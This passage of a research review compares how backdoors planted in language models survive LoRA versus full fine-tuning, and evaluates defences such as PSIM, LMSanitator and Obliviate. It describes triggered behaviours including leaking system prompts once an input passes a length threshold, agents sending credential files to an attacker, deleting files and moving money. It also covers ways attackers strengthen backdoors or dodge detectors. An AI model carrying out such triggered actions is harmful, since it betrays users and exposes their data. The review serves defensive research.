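*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) found complete forgetting, but it used LoRA for the later tuning and did not test full fine-tuning, so it cannot compare the two methods either. The researchers used Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model. They replaced a fifth of a coding dataset with one request for encryption code, paired with an answer that contained a fixed random key. LoRA modules of rank 32 and 64 learned to reproduce a 100-character key in full.

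After benign LoRA tuning, no part of any key appeared in the model's answers at any rank from 4 to 64. Lin and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the malicious answer. For the rank-64 module and the 100-character key, it rose from 1.04, near the minimum of 1, to about 1,090. The model had therefore lost the key, rather than ranking it just below another answer.

Lin and colleagues do not specify how they applied the benign tuning, which determines what the result means for a poisoned base. If they continued training the same module (situation C), forgetting is expected. If they merged the poisoned module into the base and attached a new one, the result would be strong evidence against the view that frozen weights preserve a backdoor.

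Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used full fine-tuning by default in *MetaBackdoor* and reported no LoRA results for tuning after the backdoor was planted. They compared the two methods only for planting, where LoRA modules of rank 8 to 32 learned the backdoor about as well as full fine-tuning did. Their persistence test therefore cannot show whether later tuning with LoRA would have left more of the backdoor in place.

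The trigger in this attack is the length of the input, not any special words. Once the input passes a threshold, the model reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. Wen and colleagues planted this behaviour with a dataset of coding requests. Just past the threshold of 64 tokens, the model leaked the prompt correctly in every test. After they tuned the model on AG's News, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

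The two outcomes may differ because of what each model had to store. Lin and colleagues' model had to store a random key in its parameters, and later training could corrupt any part of it. Wen and colleagues' model only had to copy text from its input, and it leaked system prompts it had never seen in training, including random strings. Clean tuning is unlikely to remove a skill as general as copying, so only the link between length and copying had to survive.

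### Agents trained in two stages

Backdoors can be more dangerous in agents because they can cause actions, such as uploading a password file. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a backdoor persists when a developer trains the model first on examples of successful work (supervised tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving tasks.

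They planted the backdoor by updating the full model. They do not name the method for the developer's supervised tuning, but it was probably full fine-tuning too, since it used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. Either way, they tested only one tuning method, so the experiment cannot compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

Zhan and colleagues tested three Qwen coding models as agents that fix software bugs. The trigger is a fixed comment in a code file or task description, and the target is a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. They count a success only if the agent issues the exact command, with the right file and destination. The "designed to persist" columns refer to a version of the backdoor that they strengthened before release.

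| Model | At release | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning | Designed to persist, after supervised tuning | Designed to persist, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

These figures come from a strict design in which the attacker's data, the developer's data and the test data share no tasks. Much more of the backdoor survived in an earlier version with some overlap, where the 7B model's ASR fell from 100% to 40% after supervised tuning and was 44% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The attacker's and developer's data had only two complete training sequences in common, so exact duplicates probably don't explain the gap, but this count excludes different attempts at the same task. The 20% from the strict design is the better estimate for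 an attacker who has no access to the developer's tasks.

The change from 40% to 44% is too small to show that reinforcement learning strengthened the backdoor, because each figure is based on 100 triggered inputs and has a standard error of about five points. There was one larger increase, from 51% to 70%, in the earlier version when the trigger appeared at the first possible place in the interaction. In the strict design, the same model stayed at 2% in that test.

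Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoor because it changed the weights so little. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the rate in supervised tuning, and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. With Adam, whose steps scale with the learning rate, the weights could move only about 1/2,000 as far in total. The rewards also depended only on ordinary bug-fixing, so nothing penalised the malicious command.

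More supervised tuning helped much only when the data were new. Another 3,100 updates on the original examples lowered the 7B model's ASR from 20% to 17%. From near that point, a further 3,100 updates on unused examples lowered it to 2%, while a shorter continuation on the original examples left it at 16%. The new examples were failed attempts at tasks, so novelty was not the only difference. But the result resembles the earlier finding for POR, which faded more with new data than with extra passes over the same data.

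To make the backdoor persist, Zhan and colleagues trained a small LoRA update on the poisoned model and merged it before release. They trained the update to keep the model useful, make it more certain of the malicious command, and align the backdoor's gradient with that of clean training. They estimated the developer's gradient from separate benign data, much as PETA simulates the user's module.

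They also varied the two properties separately, using the earlier data split. With alignment held roughly constant, the ASR after supervised tuning rose from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. The ASR at release doesn't measure this difference, since two models may both issue the command every time but with very different degrees of certainty. Some of the variation in persistence between other studies may therefore reflect how thoroughly each attacker trained the backdoor.

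The 30B results are less informative than the model's size suggests. The model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before poisoning and only 20 afterwards, so a developer would probably have rejected the poisoned version. The clean 7B model solved none of the tasks, and its tuned, poisoned version solved 27. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about highly capable agents.

### When a new behaviour replaces the old one

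Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but their main results do not separate the two. In the later training, they deliberately planted a second backdoor on top of the first instead of using clean data, so the results show what happens when new training teaches the model another triggered action.

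The backdoors' triggers are features of an ordinary session: the user's location, the user's IP address, the language of the request or its formal style. The triggered actions include deleting files and transferring money. Across 115 experiments, the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases, and the first persisted in roughly 15%. Most of the rest were rerouted, so the old trigger caused the new backdoor's action.

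Rerouting can make the ASR misleading for agents. Huang and colleagues trained each backdoor to produce a short phrase when it recognised its trigger, so that they could measure recognition separately from action. A rerouted model still recognises the old trigger, but the ASR for the original action is close to zero. Researchers who measured only that action would count the backdoor as forgotten, although the attacker could still use the trigger to cause harm.

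Their planting runs support testing each method at several learning rates. When the rate was too low, LoRA failed to learn some backdoors. At high rates, six LoRA configurations had an ASR of 100% but completed only 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks. Full fine-tuning also damaged the model at some rates.

### Why forgetting may differ from classifiers

The studies differ in almost every feature that might matter for forgetting:

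| Study | Later tuning | Trigger | Triggered output | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, P-Trojan on Qwen2.5 1.5B | Full, no SST-2 in second round | Trained tokens | Fixed refusal | 100% to 67% |
| Lin and colleagues, 100-character key, rank 64 | LoRA | One coding request | Memorised key | Whole key to none of it |
| Wen and colleagues | Full | Input length | Copy of the system prompt | Up to 100%, then about 40% |
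| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | Probably full | Fixed code comment | Exact command | 100% to 20% |

**Long outputs.** A backdoor in a classifier needs one correct choice, but a backdoor that generates a string needs many in a row. If tuning leaves the model with a 95% chance of sampling each correct token, a one-token answer is right 95% of the time, but a 50-token answer is entirely right only about 8% of the time. A test that requires the exact long answer would therefore make the same damage to the backdoor look much greater. The success rate would fall less for an attack that needs only a recognisable refusal or a harmful theme.

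The target output may also be easier to forget than a class label. In a sentiment classifier, the attacker's label is a normal answer that clean examples continue to reinforce. A refusal, a key or a malicious command never appears as the answer in the user's data, so clean training can make it less likely with or without the trigger. This may explain why full fine-tuning on SST-2 reduced BadNet's ASR from 87% to 4% in LLaMA3.2, while Zhao and colleagues' classifiers often kept their backdoors after clean tuning on the attacker's own dataset.

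**A different task.** Users often tune a generative model for a task unrelated to the one the attacker poisoned. As with classifiers, this can protect the backdoor, but it can also damage both the old task and the backdoor, as P-Trojan's drop to 67% suggests. Lin and colleagues' trigger was a coding request much like those in their benign data, so clean training may have directly changed the model's response to it.

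Clean data hardly ever contain a rare string, but they often contain inputs long enough to activate a length trigger. Some of Wen and colleagues' news articles were longer than the threshold, so tuning probably included triggered examples with normal answers, which would train the model against the backdoor. A location or language trigger could fade the same way if the user's data include it, but an English-only dataset would do little to weaken a French-language trigger. Zhan and colleagues' fixed comment is closer to a rare string, although it appears inside code.

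If the base model is frozen, these pressures act only through the module. These studies leave open whether training a module suppresses an unwanted refusal or command as effectively as full fine-tuning does.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In all of these studies, researchers planted the backdoors themselves and tested them in controlled settings. None documents a real-world case in which a poisoned base model kept its backdoor after a user tuned it with PEFT.

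The conditions for such a case exist. Li and colleagues describe the open sharing of LoRA modules and merged weights as common. Companies also build products on other developers' models. Zhan and colleagues point to Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built on the open model Kimi K2.5. They don't suggest that Composer 2 contains a backdoor, and Cursor trained it far more extensively than a typical LoRA user would.

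The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A user who doesn't know the trigger would see a model with normal accuracy, and an agent that sends out a file once in thousands of sessions might leave no obvious sign that its weights were responsible. Even after discovering the incident, an investigator would have to distinguish a backdoor in the base model from poisoned tuning data, a malicious module, or harmful instructions hidden in a file the agent read.

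## Defences as tests of the explanation

Users who can't rule out a backdoor in a downloaded base need a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Defences change different parts of the system, so each one also tests whether the backdoor depends on the part it changes. For example, RoRA strengthened the module's update, and most of the backdoors then failed.

### A detector trained on random labels

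Zhao and colleagues built a defence that rejects suspicious inputs and leaves the poisoned model as it is. A poisoned classifier is almost completely confident in the target label when the trigger is present, and their Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM) looks for this confidence. It works in four steps:

1. The user copies the clean tuning data and replaces every label with a random one.
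2. The user trains an extra module on the poisoned base with these labels. The main experiments used P-tuning v1.
3. For each incoming text, this detector computes a confidence, which is the probability of its most likely label.
4. If the confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.7 or 0.75, the system rejects the text. Otherwise, the ordinary tuned model classifies it.

Random labels make the detector unsure about ordinary text. With two equally common labels, a detector that gives one of them the probability p has an expected loss of

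−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This loss has its minimum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 it is 2.31, so training strongly discourages confidence on clean text. The training data contain no triggers, so nothing directly penalises confidence on triggered text.

The table shows results on SST-2 for bases poisoned with IMDB and then tuned with LoRA:

| Base | Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, PSIM | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, PSIM |
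|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare string | 99.70% | 7.92% | 92.00% | 90.02% |
| BERT | Sentence | 100% | 17.82% | 92.49% | 86.34% |
| BERT | Syntax | 79.32% | 33.03% | 92.31% | 86.87% |
| RoBERTa | Rare string | 99.74% | 0% | 95.71% | 95.66% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 87.09% | 0.14% | 95.68% | 95.62% |
| RoBERTa | Syntax | 71.10% | 7.40% | 95.79% | 95.13% |
| LLaMA | Rare string | 100% | 0% | 95.94% | 94.78% |
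| LLaMA | Sentence | 100% | 0% | 96.10% | 94.51% |
| LLaMA | Syntax | 70.85% | 29.04% | 95.61% | 94.07% |

PSIM cut the average ASR from 89.8% to 10.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points on average. Clean accuracy fell by about six points in two of the BERT settings, presumably because the detector rejected clean reviews. On an unpoisoned BERT, PSIM lowered accuracy by 0.14 to 1.08 points, depending on the tuning method.

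Syntactic triggers were the hardest to detect. On CR with LLaMA and LoRA, the model still assigned the target label to 59.46% of syntactically triggered texts. Clean data probably contain similar syntax, so training on random labels also lowers the detector's confidence on triggered texts.

On BERT with the rare string, the fully fine-tuned detector was, surprisingly, the most effective. It left a LoRA classifier with an ASR of 3.63%, compared with 7.92% for a P-tuning v1 detector, 15.40% for a LoRA detector and 27.79% for a P-tuning v2 detector. PSIM therefore doesn't need a frozen base to keep the link between trigger and label, since the link survived updating every weight on random labels. However, this test used only one base and one trigger, and ordinary full fine-tuning had also left an ASR of 77.63% in that setting. RoBERTa would have been a harder test, because full fine-tuning removed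 most of the backdoor there.

Zhao and colleagues also report that very high thresholds hurt clean accuracy. This is puzzling, because a higher threshold should make the detector reject fewer clean texts. They chose the threshold by hand and list the lack of a better method as a limitation.

### Why the detector fails on task-agnostic backdoors

Kim and colleagues also ran PSIM in the 27 RoBERTa-base settings where they had measured the POR, NeuBA and BadPre attacks without a defence. PSIM brought the any-of-six ASR below 1% in only four settings, all against POR. In the other 23, the ASR was at least 20%, and it was 99.77% against NeuBA with LoRA on SST-2.

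Kim and colleagues explain that task-agnostic triggers hardly change the model's confidence. Such a backdoor stores no label, so when the user trains the classification layer on random labels, the layer does not learn to assign high confidence to the attacker's vector.

The layer may still give a confident prediction by accident. Suppose it has learned the tiny weights (0.1, 0.1) and no offset. An ordinary output of (2, 1) scores 0.3, a probability of 57%. A predefined vector of (10, 10) scores 2, a probability of 88%, which would exceed the threshold. PSIM could therefore catch a task-agnostic trigger when its vector lies far from ordinary outputs in a direction the layer happens to use, which may be what happened in the four successes. PSIM's results are thus evidence that task-specific backdoors store a strong link to a label, but they tell us little about backdoors that store no label.

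### Searching for the attacker's vectors

LMSanitator, a defence by Wei and colleagues, searches directly for the predefined vectors. Earlier defences tried to reconstruct the trigger, which is difficult because words are discrete and a small change to a word's embedding usually doesn't produce another word's embedding. Wei and colleagues ran one such method, PICCOLO, on twelve kinds of language model poisoned with POR, and it found none of the true triggers. LMSanitator found at least one true predefined vector in all twelve.

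The search relies on two properties of these backdoors. A trigger moves the output far from its normal position, and it moves the outputs for different texts to nearly the same place. Wei and colleagues insert seven trainable vectors at a random position among a text's word embeddings, keep the base frozen and train the vectors to minimise

L = λ_D L_D + λ_div L_div + λ_P L_P

L_D falls as the output moves away from that of an unaltered copy of the model. L_div falls as the outputs for different texts become more alike. L_P is meant to keep the search away from vectors it has already found. Their weights are 1, 1 and 0.5.

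A single search often fails, so LMSanitator repeats it from many starting points. It then discards candidates that came from embeddings outside the normal range or that failed to make the outputs alike. The defender needs only about 2,000 clean, unlabelled sentences and doesn't need to know the trigger.

In an ablation on BERT-base without L_P, the search found only two different vectors in 1,000 attempts. With L_P, it found three in 53.

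Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator's detection on 480 clean and 480 poisoned models, with 30 attempts per model. It classified 92.8% of the models correctly, with 29 false alarms and 40 misses. It did worst on RoBERTa-large, missing 27 of 120 poisoned models.

A user who checks models from a public repository would face a different mix of clean and poisoned models. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, the user would get about 66 false alarms for every real detection at these error rates. An alarm would then be a reason to look more closely or download another model, but only weak evidence of an attack.

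Once a model is under suspicion, the defender can search for longer to recover more of its vectors. With 1,000 attempts per model, LMSanitator found 239 of the 252 vectors that Wei and colleagues had planted in 42 models. It also found 11 of the 12 vectors in two poisoned models that NeuBA's creators had published on Hugging Face. These two were the only models tested that Wei and colleagues had not poisoned themselves, and they too came from researchers rather than a real attack.

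### Why the monitor needs a frozen base

Finding a vector doesn't disable the backdoor, so LMSanitator compares the sign of each entry in the tuned model's output with the signs of the recovered vectors. If more than 80% match, which means at least 615 for a width of 768, it treats the input as triggered. It then deletes short stretches of words, moving one position at a time, until the match disappears, and classifies the remaining text. A triggered email can still receive its correct label instead of being rejected.

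If the sign of each entry in a clean output were an independent coin toss, the chance of a false match would be about 10⁻⁶⁶. Real outputs are less random, and a 75% chance of agreement per entry would raise the figure to 0.05%. In the cases Wei and colleagues plotted, the monitor flagged no clean inputs.

The monitor depends on the same persistence that makes PEFT risky. When the base is frozen, the trigger usually still produces an output close to the recovered vector after tuning. Full fine-tuning can move that output, so the stored signs may no longer match even if the trigger still forces a label.

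Wei and colleagues also timed a version of their monitor that passes each input through the original base and then through the tuned model. This version roughly doubled inference time, while the standard monitor added 7% to 20%. The slower version should also work after full fine-tuning if the user keeps the original base, so only the standard monitor strictly needs a frozen base.

The next table averages Wei and colleagues' results over four base models and six datasets, with prompt-tuning throughout:

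| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, LMSanitator |
|---|---|---|
| BToP | 97.6% | 1.3% |
| POR | 81.7% | 2.5% |
| NeuBA | 72.0% | 8.7% |

These are best-case figures, because Wei and colleagues added any planted vectors that the search had missed to the monitor's list. The defence was least effective where tuning had already disturbed the triggered outputs. With NeuBA on five-class Yelp reviews, the ASR on BERT-base was still 37.13%, so a trigger can cause errors without producing anything close to the planted vector.

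Kim and colleagues consider LMSanitator unsuitable for types of PEFT other than prompt-tuning. That seems too strong for attacks such as POR, since triggered outputs stayed close to the predefined vectors in Kim and colleagues' adapter models. LMSanitator's monitor should therefore work with adapters too, though Wei and colleagues tested it only with prompts. It cannot detect a backdoor if the attacker planted no fixed output.

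An attacker can try to evade the search, but doing so weakens the attack. Wei and colleagues added a term to the poisoning loss that scatters the outputs of triggered texts. In a POR test on AG's News, a moderate setting cut the detection rate to 50%. The any-of-six ASR was 78%, but a given trigger produced its expected label only 38% of the time. A slightly stronger setting cut detection to 3%, but the ASR fell to 41%, control over the label to 18%, and clean accuracy from 92% to 88%.

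An attacker who needs a particular label therefore loses most of the control over which label the classifier outputs by making the backdoor stealthy. An attacker who only wants the classifier to make mistakes loses less, and at the moderate setting still has a useful backdoor with an even chance of escaping detection.

### Strengthening the module and flattening attention

Obliviate, the defence by Kim and colleagues, trains the module to disrupt the backdoor. The base stays frozen, and the user adds two terms to the ordinary task loss:

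L = L_task − λ_amp Σ ‖W_p‖ + λ_reg Σ ‖a_h‖

W_p are the module's weight matrices, so minimising the second term makes them larger. Module weights normally start small, and Kim and colleagues argue that this leaves the modules too weak to compete with the poisoned base model.

In the third term, a_h is the list of attention weights that one attention head uses to build the summary vector. Trigger tokens received unusually high attention weights in the poisoned models. A head's weights sum to 1, and their norm is smallest when they are equal. For 16 tokens, the norm is 0.25 with equal weights and 1 if a single token has all the weight. Penalising the norm therefore makes it harder for one token to dominate the output, even though the module trains only on clean text.

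Kim and colleagues chose the largest λ_amp and λ_reg that lowered accuracy on clean validation data by no more than 2%, which a user could do without knowing the trigger. RoRA gave users no comparable way to choose its settings.

Over the 27 RoBERTa settings, Obliviate cut the average any-of-six ASR from 87.4% to 3.8%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points on average and by at most 2.91. The defence was slightly less effective with LoRA (5.0% ASR) than with adapters (3.1%) or prefixes (3.2%). On clean base models, it reduced SST-2 accuracy by 0.11 to 1.31 points.

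Kim and colleagues also measured how closely triggered outputs resembled the attacker's target. In adapter models for SST-2, Obliviate reduced the similarity to the level of an unpoisoned model at every layer. The frozen weights still contained the backdoor, but a module trained without any triggers stopped it from controlling the output. The backdoor therefore remains after ordinary tuning because the base is frozen, and it still works partly because ordinary modules are too weak to suppress it.

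To separate the two terms, Kim and colleagues applied them one at a time to task-specific backdoors on SST-2:

| Module | Trigger | ASR, no defence | Attention term only | Larger weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Word | 100% | 7.33% | 5.06% | 2.57% |
| Adapter | Syntax | 95.50% | 34.65% | 52.52% | 31.36% |
| Adapter | Style | 100% | 31.58% | 24.34% | 14.69% |
| LoRA | Word | 100% | 5.88% | 7.38% | 2.76% |
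| LoRA | Syntax | 94.19% | 56.14% | 34.76% | 34.00% |
| LoRA | Style | 100% | 99.12% | 26.32% | 22.37% |
| Prefix | Word | 100% | 3.44% | 26.10% | 2.08% |
| Prefix | Syntax | 94.85% | 69.85% | 45.29% | 42.98% |
| Prefix | Style | 100% | 20.50% | 19.63% | 16.78% |

Enlarging the weights helped in every row, which supports the claim that ordinary modules are too weak. This result also supports the spectral account more directly than RoRA's results do, because nothing in this experiment steers the update away from the base model's directions. The enlarged modules still learned different directions during training, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of strength.

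The attention term worked well against inserted words, as expected if the backdoor acts through attention to a few tokens. Under LoRA it did nothing against the style trigger, which is spread over the whole sentence. With adapters and prefixes it reduced the ASR for style, so part of its effect must come from something other than suppressing a single token. Between 31% and 43% of syntactic attacks succeeded against the full method. Some of these successes may be due to damage to the sentence, which can't be ruled out because Kim and colleagues give no ASR for a clean model here.

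The first added term also means that the loss can always fall further if the weights grow, so training has no natural end point, and too much training harms accuracy. Kim and colleagues used each module's standard training length and found the defence effective after 10 or 20 epochs.

The Obliviate paper also tests attackers who expect the defence. These attackers enlarged the base model's own weights and spread attention evenly on poisoned examples. With Obliviate, the ASR was between 4.78% and 10.62%, but the modified attack was weaker even without the defence. Its average ASR per trigger against an undefended LoRA model was 29.53%, compared with 95.06% for ordinary POR. A stronger test would have the attacker train the base model against a simulated Obliviate module, as PETA does with an ordinary PEFT module.

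### Diluting the poisoned weights

Some defences alter the base itself. Fine-mixing combines the weights of the poisoned model with those of a clean one and then tunes the result. Zhao and colleagues compared it with PSIM on two 7-billion-parameter models with the rare-string trigger and SST-2:

| Base and defence | Full | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 98.57% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
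| Vicuna, Fine-mixing | 6.49% | 43.12% | 21.34% | 15.84% |
| Vicuna, PSIM | 5.72% | 5.39% | 6.49% | 5.39% |
| MPT, none | 32.78% | 100% | 99.45% | 98.46% |
| MPT, Fine-mixing | 12.87% | 9.68% | 37.18% | 36.30% |
| MPT, PSIM | 0.99% | 2.09% | 2.09% | 2.09% |

Diluting the poisoned weights lowered the ASR under every tuning method, which confirms that these weights carry the backdoor. In five of the six comparisons, PEFT left a higher ASR than full fine-tuning after the same mixing. This is expected if later full fine-tuning removes part of the diluted backdoor and PEFT can't. Fine-mixing needs a trustworthy clean copy of the model, and a user who has one could use that copy instead.

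RECIPE purifies the base model before tuning. In Kim and colleagues' tests with POR on SST-2, the attack success rate after RECIPE was 12.72% to 32.38%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points. They argue that full fine-tuning can repair the damage purification does to the base, whereas PEFT keeps the damaged weights frozen. Applying Obliviate to a purified base did not consistently improve on Obliviate alone.

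*Lethe* (2025) extends dilution to generative models. It trains a clean model on a small dataset, merges it with the poisoned one, and adds harmless, relevant text to the prompt to draw attention away from the trigger.

In weak-to-strong unlearning, which Zhao and other researchers proposed in 2025, the defender fully fine-tunes a small clean model, then uses it as a teacher for the large poisoned model while training only a PEFT module on the large one. This reverses their distillation attack, where the small teacher carried the backdoor. The comparison suggests that a module can learn to strengthen or weaken a backdoor, depending on its training signal. But a teacher that processes only clean text can't demonstrate the right answer to text containing the trigger, so any protection would have to come indirectly, from the large model learning the task better.

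*P2P*, another 2025 defence, deals with poisoned tuning data. The defender adds a harmless trigger and safe alternative labels to some training examples, so that the model learns a benign backdoor that overrides the malicious one. It therefore tests situation A and provides little evidence about a poisoned base that stays frozen.

### What each defence costs

PEFT lets one base serve many tasks. Ten fully tuned copies of RoBERTa-base, at 476 MB each, need about 4.8 GB of storage. One shared base with ten LoRA modules, each 0.47% of its size, needs about 0.5 GB. A defence that gives each task its own base loses this advantage.

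| Defence | Extra work before use | Extra work per input | What happens to a triggered input | Can tasks share one base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSIM | One detector module per task | A second pass through the model | The system rejects it | Yes |
| LMSanitator | 6 to 44 minutes to test a base; 3 to 24 hours for a full search | 7% to 20% more time | The system removes the trigger and classifies the rest | Yes |
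| Obliviate | Two extra loss terms for each module | None | The model classifies it | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Training every weight for each task | None | The model classifies it | No |

Kim and colleagues object that PSIM needs an auxiliary model for each task. The detector is another small module on the same base, so it takes little storage, but each input must pass through the base twice. Rejecting inputs can also create extra work. A spam filter may reasonably discard a suspicious message, but a system that processes insurance claims would need someone to read every text it rejected.

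LMSanitator has to search a base model only once, and every module on that base can reuse the result. Removing a trigger takes longer than detecting it, because the system runs the model again for each deletion it tries. A one-word trigger in a 50-word text could require up to 50 extra passes. An attacker could exploit this to slow the service down.

### Compared with full fine-tuning first

A user could instead run full fine-tuning on clean data and accept the extra storage. Zhao and colleagues used the same poisoned bases throughout, so their results can be compared directly. On SST-2 with the IMDB proxy, full fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 43.4%, whereas LoRA with PSIM left 10.6% and had the lower ASR in all nine settings. Full fine-tuning with PSIM left 7.3%. Against task-specific backdoors, then, adding the detector lowers ASR more than unfreezing the base does.

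The comparison is less clear for task-agnostic backdoors. Kim and colleagues' main results include no ASR for full fine-tuning, so they don't show how much Obliviate improves on it. Full fine-tuning weakened POR only gradually as the training set grew, so a user with little data may store a separate copy of the model that still contains much of the backdoor. LMSanitator's search needs only unlabelled text, so it doesn't depend on the size of the user's dataset.

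A user might also fully fine-tune the base once on a general clean dataset, then share it among many modules. This would keep the storage advantage, but the three studies' main comparisons don't include it. RECIPE is the closest test, and its results suggest that cleaning the base thoroughly enough to remove the backdoor may also damage abilities that later modules need.

Users also can't tell whether full fine-tuning or Obliviate has removed a backdoor, since clean accuracy looks normal either way. LMSanitator can at least report a suspicious vector, and a user who gets that warning can discard the base model before tuning anything.
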